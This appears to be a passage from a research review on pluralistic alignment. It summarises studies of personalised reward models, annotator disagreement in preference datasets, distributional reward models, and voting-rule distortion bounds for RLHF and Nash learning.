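DPL can show that people disagree about a response, but not which people would want it. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL) to recover this information. An encoder turns a few comparisons from one user into a short numerical description of that user's tastes, and a reward model uses the description to score responses. Training rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices and penalises descriptions that are far from a standard distribution. The dataset must record which comparisons came from the same person, but it needs no other information about that person.

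In a toy problem with four simulated reward functions, a standard model averaged them, DPL produced a wide spread, and VPL recovered all four. Poddar and colleagues then tested the methods on language data with simulated users. In the Pets dataset, two users agree on the best and worst of four animals but rank the middle two differently. In the other datasets, which use existing ratings of AI responses, each simulated user cares about one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows how often reward models built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, correctly predicted users' choices.

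| Dataset | Standard | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, disputed pairs only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two users with different priorities | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four users with different priorities | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

With Llama-2-7B, the results for two users were similar, at 47.2%, 49.5% and 76.4%. The standard model and DPL scored low largely because the two-user dataset leaves out every pair on which the users agree, so a model that doesn't know who is choosing can do little better than guess. The comparison is better evidence of how much a few examples from the same user can help than of a flaw in how DPL fits the data.

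VPL still beat the earlier methods when the researchers flipped a quarter of the example choices at test time. When they flipped half, the examples contained no information and VPL did no better than a standard model. The tests on the ratings data assumed that new users would answer two to eight questions from a fixed survey, which is more than most people do before using a chatbot.

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the encoder can also fail in training through posterior collapse, in which its description of a user stops carrying information about that user. The researchers tested for this by reversing every choice a user had made. A working encoder produced a mirror-image description from the reversed choices, and the researchers built a new training method around that property.

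### Learning safety from people with different goals

People who want different things may still agree about what is dangerous. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, give each simulated user a personal goal and the same large penalty for unsafe actions. If the penalty is large enough, every user prefers any safe course of action to any unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited data also ranks every safe course of action above every unsafe one, because the Borda count preserves unanimous preferences.

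That reward model is hard for a developer to reuse for a new task because it has also learned the users' goals. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the model's ranking matches that group's ranking completely. With ten possible actions, any share above 90% is enough. The threshold falls to 64% if at least four other actions lie between every disputed pair in the group's own ranking.

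Their solution builds on VPL, using the inferred user descriptions to learn a range of behaviours, which should all be safe because every user wanted safety. A controller then switches between these behaviours to maximise reward on the new task.

The experiments used six simulated control environments, where agents had to reach targets or move at certain speeds while avoiding forbidden areas or obeying speed limits. In the averages below, a reward of 1 equals that of a method that knows the true safety rule, and a cost of 1 equals that of an agent trained only on the task.

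| Method | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus learned reward, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Lin and Brown's two versions | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |

The task-only agent earned the most because it ignored the limits. The new method avoided nearly all the violations and earned slightly less reward than the method that knew the rule. When one user's goal supplied ten times as much data as the others, the new method's average reward and cost changed by less than 0.02, while adding the learned reward to the task reward became noticeably less effective. The worst result was in the Reach environment, where one version still had a safety cost of 0.17.

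A small language experiment gave a similar result. The agent chose between prewritten responses, some of them harmful, using preferences from two simulated users who supplied 80% and 20% of the data. Training on the task alone gave a reward of 0.95 and a safety cost of 0.24. The new method reduced the safety cost to zero but also lowered the reward to 0.75. The setup was much simpler than a chatbot, with only one query and three categories of response.

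The method depends on users agreeing about safety and reporting their views honestly. When Lin and Brown flipped some preference labels at random, safety got worse, although task reward barely changed. The jailbreak experiment does not meet the first condition, since the model trained on helpfulness judgements preferred the harmful response in about half the pairs. Without a shared safety preference in the data, the proof does not guarantee that a reward model will rank the safe response higher.

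## Evidence from repeated human judgements and what it means for pluralistic alignment

Most of the disagreement in the experiments so far came from simulated users or relabelled data. To study real disagreement, researchers need to have several people judge the same pair of responses and keep every judgement. Such data also matter for pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that serve people with different values and tastes, because the best way to serve them depends on what they disagree about.

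### How often people disagree, and about what

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs. They chose a winner or a tie, and marked whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated the helpfulness of both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the gap between a person's two ratings serves as that person's preference. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original HelpSteer2 release left out the pairs with high disagreement, so a reward model trained on it would have had too few examples of disagreement to learn from.

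The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded likely causes. One pair can have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Error in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

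Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than careless annotation. In one case, people disagreed about whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces was better.

That seems plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the text and didn't ask the annotators. Almost any two responses differ in length, including pairs on which everyone agrees, so a difference between two responses doesn't prove that it caused the disagreement. The researchers' own labels also matched only moderately well (kappa just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

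### Testing DPL on real disagreement

Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on these data, all based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, and measured two things. The first, preference accuracy, is how often an annotator chose the response that the model scored higher. It can't get near 100%, because on a pair where annotators split three to one, even the best prediction matches only 75% of their choices.

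The other measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well a model detects disagreement. It is the probability that the model rates a pair on which annotators strongly diverged as more divisive than a pair on which they agreed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For a single-score model, the researchers treated a small gap between a pair's two scores as a sign of disagreement. For a mean-and-variance model, they also counted large standard deviations.

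| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| DPL, mean and variance | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' version | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier trained on 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

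The Bradley-Terry models were slightly worse than chance at detecting disagreement, even when trained on every annotator's choice. As Fang and colleagues point out, such a model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. But training on all the labels also shrank the gaps on pairs where annotators agreed. On MultiPref pairs with a clear favourite, the average probability the model assigned to its chosen response fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

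DPL's mean-and-variance model was a little better than chance at detecting disagreement, but barely better than chance at predicting choices on MultiPref. Siththaranjan and colleagues had found that the same method matched the standard model's accuracy on Anthropic's data. The poor result may therefore depend on the data or the training setup as well as on the method.

Zhang and colleagues' version keeps the mean and variance but also uses annotators' reports of ties and preference strength. It predicts the difference between the two scores and divides the possible values into bands. A difference within 0.5 of zero means a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 means a slight preference, and anything larger means a significant one. Training matches the predicted share of each judgement to the share observed among annotators. The bands also fix the scale of the scores, which ordinary comparisons do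 not determine.

The method also includes the correlation term described earlier, based on how many annotators call a pair a tie. Suppose a's mean score is 1 above b's and both standard deviations are 1. The model predicts that 14% of annotators will prefer b by at least a slight margin if the scores are independent, but only 7% if their correlation is 0.5. Without the correlation term, predicting so few dissenters would require smaller standard deviations.

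These changes restored the lost accuracy and improved detection on both datasets. The researchers compared DPL only with all the changes combined, so the results don't show whether the correlation, the ties or the strength of preference mattered most. Detection is also still weak. An AUROC of 0.615 means that, given one divisive pair and one agreed pair, the method ranks them the wrong way round almost 39% of the time.

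A weak classifier can still help people decide which prompts to check. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to pick the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark where a language model judges the answers. On 21 of them, some systems complied and others refused, and the AI judge preferred compliance every time. A developer who deliberately chooses caution on contested requests would lose points on all 21.

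### Rating distributions with more than one peak

The mean-and-variance model assumes a single peak, so it can't describe a response that one group rates highly and another rates poorly. Wang and colleagues instead use a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. Their reward model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score, repeating this 32 times for each response. The resulting scores can form a distribution of any shape.

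They first looked for separate peaks in the human data. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings formed separated clusters for 28% of responses, and 24% of responses received both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, 37% of overall judgements formed separated clusters. With only three to five judgements per item, some of these gaps will be due to chance. Judgements of harmlessness were much more consistent, with full agreement on 87% of MultiPref's examples. That is encouraging for methods that rely on a shared view of safety, although agreement is easy when neither response is harmful.

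The model's output had multiple peaks for 63% of responses with both low and high human ratings, but also for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. Multiple peaks are therefore only a rough sign of disagreement.

Wang and colleagues also measured the distance between the predicted and human distributions, where lower is better. One baseline always predicted the dataset's overall mix of ratings, regardless of the response.

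| Measure | Diffusion, helpfulness | Baseline, helpfulness | Diffusion, correctness | Baseline, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| L1 | 0.907 | 1.012 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

The diffusion model performed best on all three measures for helpfulness, but only on Wasserstein distance for correctness. Unlike the other two measures, Wasserstein distance gives partial credit for a near miss, such as predicting a 3 when people gave a 4. The model therefore seems to get correctness ratings roughly right but not exactly right.

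Knowing the spread helped only slightly in choosing between responses. When Wang and colleagues ranked responses by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, scores on two benchmarks rose by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Abstaining from the 30% least certain decisions helped much more, raising accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points on one of those benchmarks. An ordinary reward model could also abstain when two scores are close, so some of this gain may not depend on having a distribution.

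Unlike the original DPL experiment, this work also trained a language model. That model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 73.6 and 71.5 with two ordinary reward models. Wang and colleagues use the average score where training requires a single number, so the gain isn't evidence that the spread helped. Their reward model averaged 66.2 across standard benchmarks, well below the 76.9 of Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary model of the same size trained on far more data.

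### What a split vote can mean

Even a perfect estimate of how people split does not explain why they split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* describes three situations that would all produce an even split. Everyone might answer at random, half might firmly prefer each response, or nobody might have a preference but the form might require a choice. A developer should average out random answers, personalise for firm preferences, and ask a better question when people have no preference. The paper proves that no analysis of anonymous forced choices can distinguish the three situations.

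Asking the same person twice helps separate lasting differences between people from inconsistency in each person's answers. In an evenly split population, two different people disagree half the time. The split reflects no lasting differences if each person also contradicts their own earlier answer half the time, and only lasting differences if people never contradict themselves. In general, the gap between the two disagreement rates is half the variance between people's average answers, with the two choices coded as +1 and −1.

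Giving people the option to abstain can distinguish random answers from the absence of a preference. Repeating a question can't, because people contradict themselves in both cases. The paper proves that the two kinds of question together distinguish all three cases. The proof assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the person's views. If someone remembers their first answer and repeats it, a random choice would look like a firm preference.

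The method also needs a lot of data. The paper's simulations used 512 ordinary judgements per question, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an abstain option. MultiPref has only four judgements per pair, so a developer would have to pool similar questions. MultiPref does allow ties, but it has no repeated judgements, so we can't tell how much of its 39% would persist if the same people answered again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often express no genuine preference at all. If so, pluralistic methods would be preserving preferences that don't exist.

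Another alternative to a forced choice is to ask whether each response is acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hidden Consensus* with 20 Malaysian participants. For each of 107 prompts, three participants judged three responses. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. For instance, both 1957 and 1963 can be reasonable dates for Malaysia's independence, depending on whether the question is about Malaya or the larger federation.

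However, the participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each response had independently had a 65% chance of approval in every judgement, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses approved by a majority. The result is good evidence that forced choices hide acceptable answers, but the 79% figure alone isn't evidence of distinct cultural groups.

### Compromise and other voting rules

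The simplest policy is to keep one score and accept the Borda count's tendency to compromise. Where people disagree about length or format, a middling answer is only slightly worse for each of them than the one they prefer. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that broad acceptability rewards blandness. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, compares this approach to making a single shoe size for everyone.

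Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the compromise can get. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. A method with a distortion of 2 might deliver only half the best achievable average utility. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, choosing a over b with probability σ(s × (u(a) − u(b))). Here s measures how reliably people choose what they prefer.

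If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

In the proof, a small minority greatly values one response, while everyone else slightly prefers all the others. If the groups have the right sizes, judgements split evenly on every pair of responses, so the valuable one can't be identified. For the Borda count, the rule RLHF follows if nothing keeps the model near its starting point, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound equal to the square of this formula.

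| s | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more reliable, because occasional mistakes carry information about strength of preference.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lowest possible guarantee. It doesn't use a single score. It treats training as a game between two language models, where a model wins when people prefer its response to the other's. The solution is a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time. If a majority prefers a to b, b to c and c to a by equal margins, the solution gives each response a third of the time. If one response beats every other, the solution always gives that one.

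The difference becomes much larger when training must keep the model near its starting point. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, while RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues prove this growth using three responses, and their construction is worked out here with s at 10. Most people value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at nothing, while one person in a thousand values only b. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but the minority makes b lose slightly less often. If c appears in the comparisons at least 1,100 times as often as a or b, the reward model ranks b above a. If the starting model also almost never produces c, training can only move probability between a and b, and it favours b, even though b is worth a hundredth as much as a on average.

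This requires a severe mismatch between the responses people compared and the ones the model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the two match. Some mismatch seems likely when a developer reuses a reward model built on another system's responses, but the proof doesn't show how often such a mismatch does serious damage.

A better voting rule still gives everyone the same policy. In the Pell Grant case, unrestricted Nash learning would follow the majority preference and always omit the grant.

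### Groups, individuals and richer feedback

Serving different users differently avoids that problem. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to groups that can overlap, such as students and people on low incomes. Their method trains one policy that uses each user's group memberships, and it gives every group the same distortion guarantee that ordinary Nash learning gives the population as a whole. In a test on human ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under their method and 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

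The developer must choose the groups beforehand and know who belongs to them, in training and in use. For the Pell Grant, that means knowing or asking about income. Small groups also require more data, because the number of comparisons needed is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of users.

Full personalisation treats each user separately. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks, and argues that people with minority tastes can benefit without making the majority worse off. She accepts that personalisation could trap users in filter bubbles, lock in their present values and make manipulation easier. She proposes personalising within safety limits that apply to everyone.

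The repeated judgements give this proposal some support, because people often disagreed about length and format, where personalisation carries little risk, and mostly agreed about harmlessness. Style and harmlessness won't always be easy to separate, though, since a fifth of MultiPref's diverging pairs involved two different ways of refusing.

Developers can also collect better data before choosing any of these policies. Halpern and colleagues describe work by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues in which each person makes two comparisons instead of one. Under certain assumptions about how utilities depend on a response's features, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences. A developer could then maximise average utility, protect the worst-off or pursue some other goal. However, the dataset must record which answers came from the same person.

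Two comparisons per person also weaken Gölz and colleagues' impossibility result, because the same limit then applies only to rules that give little weight to a response that loses every head-to-head majority vote. Mentioning the Pell Grant is such a response, so a rule that serves low-income students must sometimes choose an option that most users vote against, even though most people would think it sensible for a voting rule to give such options little weight.

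### When caution hurts a minority

Risk-averse scoring can also work against a minority. In the Pell Grant example, where the advice is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the rest, ranking by the 0.01 quantile, or any other quantile below 0.8, favours silence. This is an inference from the definitions, and no experiment has tested it.

Wang and colleagues' milder penalty would have the same effect. Mentioning the grant has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4, so the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations is −0.56, and not mentioning it still ranks higher. Any multiplier above about 0.27 gives the same ranking.

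Standard deviation doesn't distinguish large benefits from large harms. A jailbroken answer and the grant advice both divide opinion, but the jailbroken answer has a severe downside and the grant advice has a mild one. A mean-and-variance model can't represent that difference. For example, a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the grant advice has a 0.01 quantile of about −9, although no user's utility is below −1.

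One possible remedy is to penalise only the chance of serious harm, for example a utility below −5. That would need a distribution that can be lopsided, such as the categorical or diffusion version. It would also need labels that place responses on an absolute scale, like the thresholds Fang and colleagues add, because comparisons alone can't show where serious harm begins.
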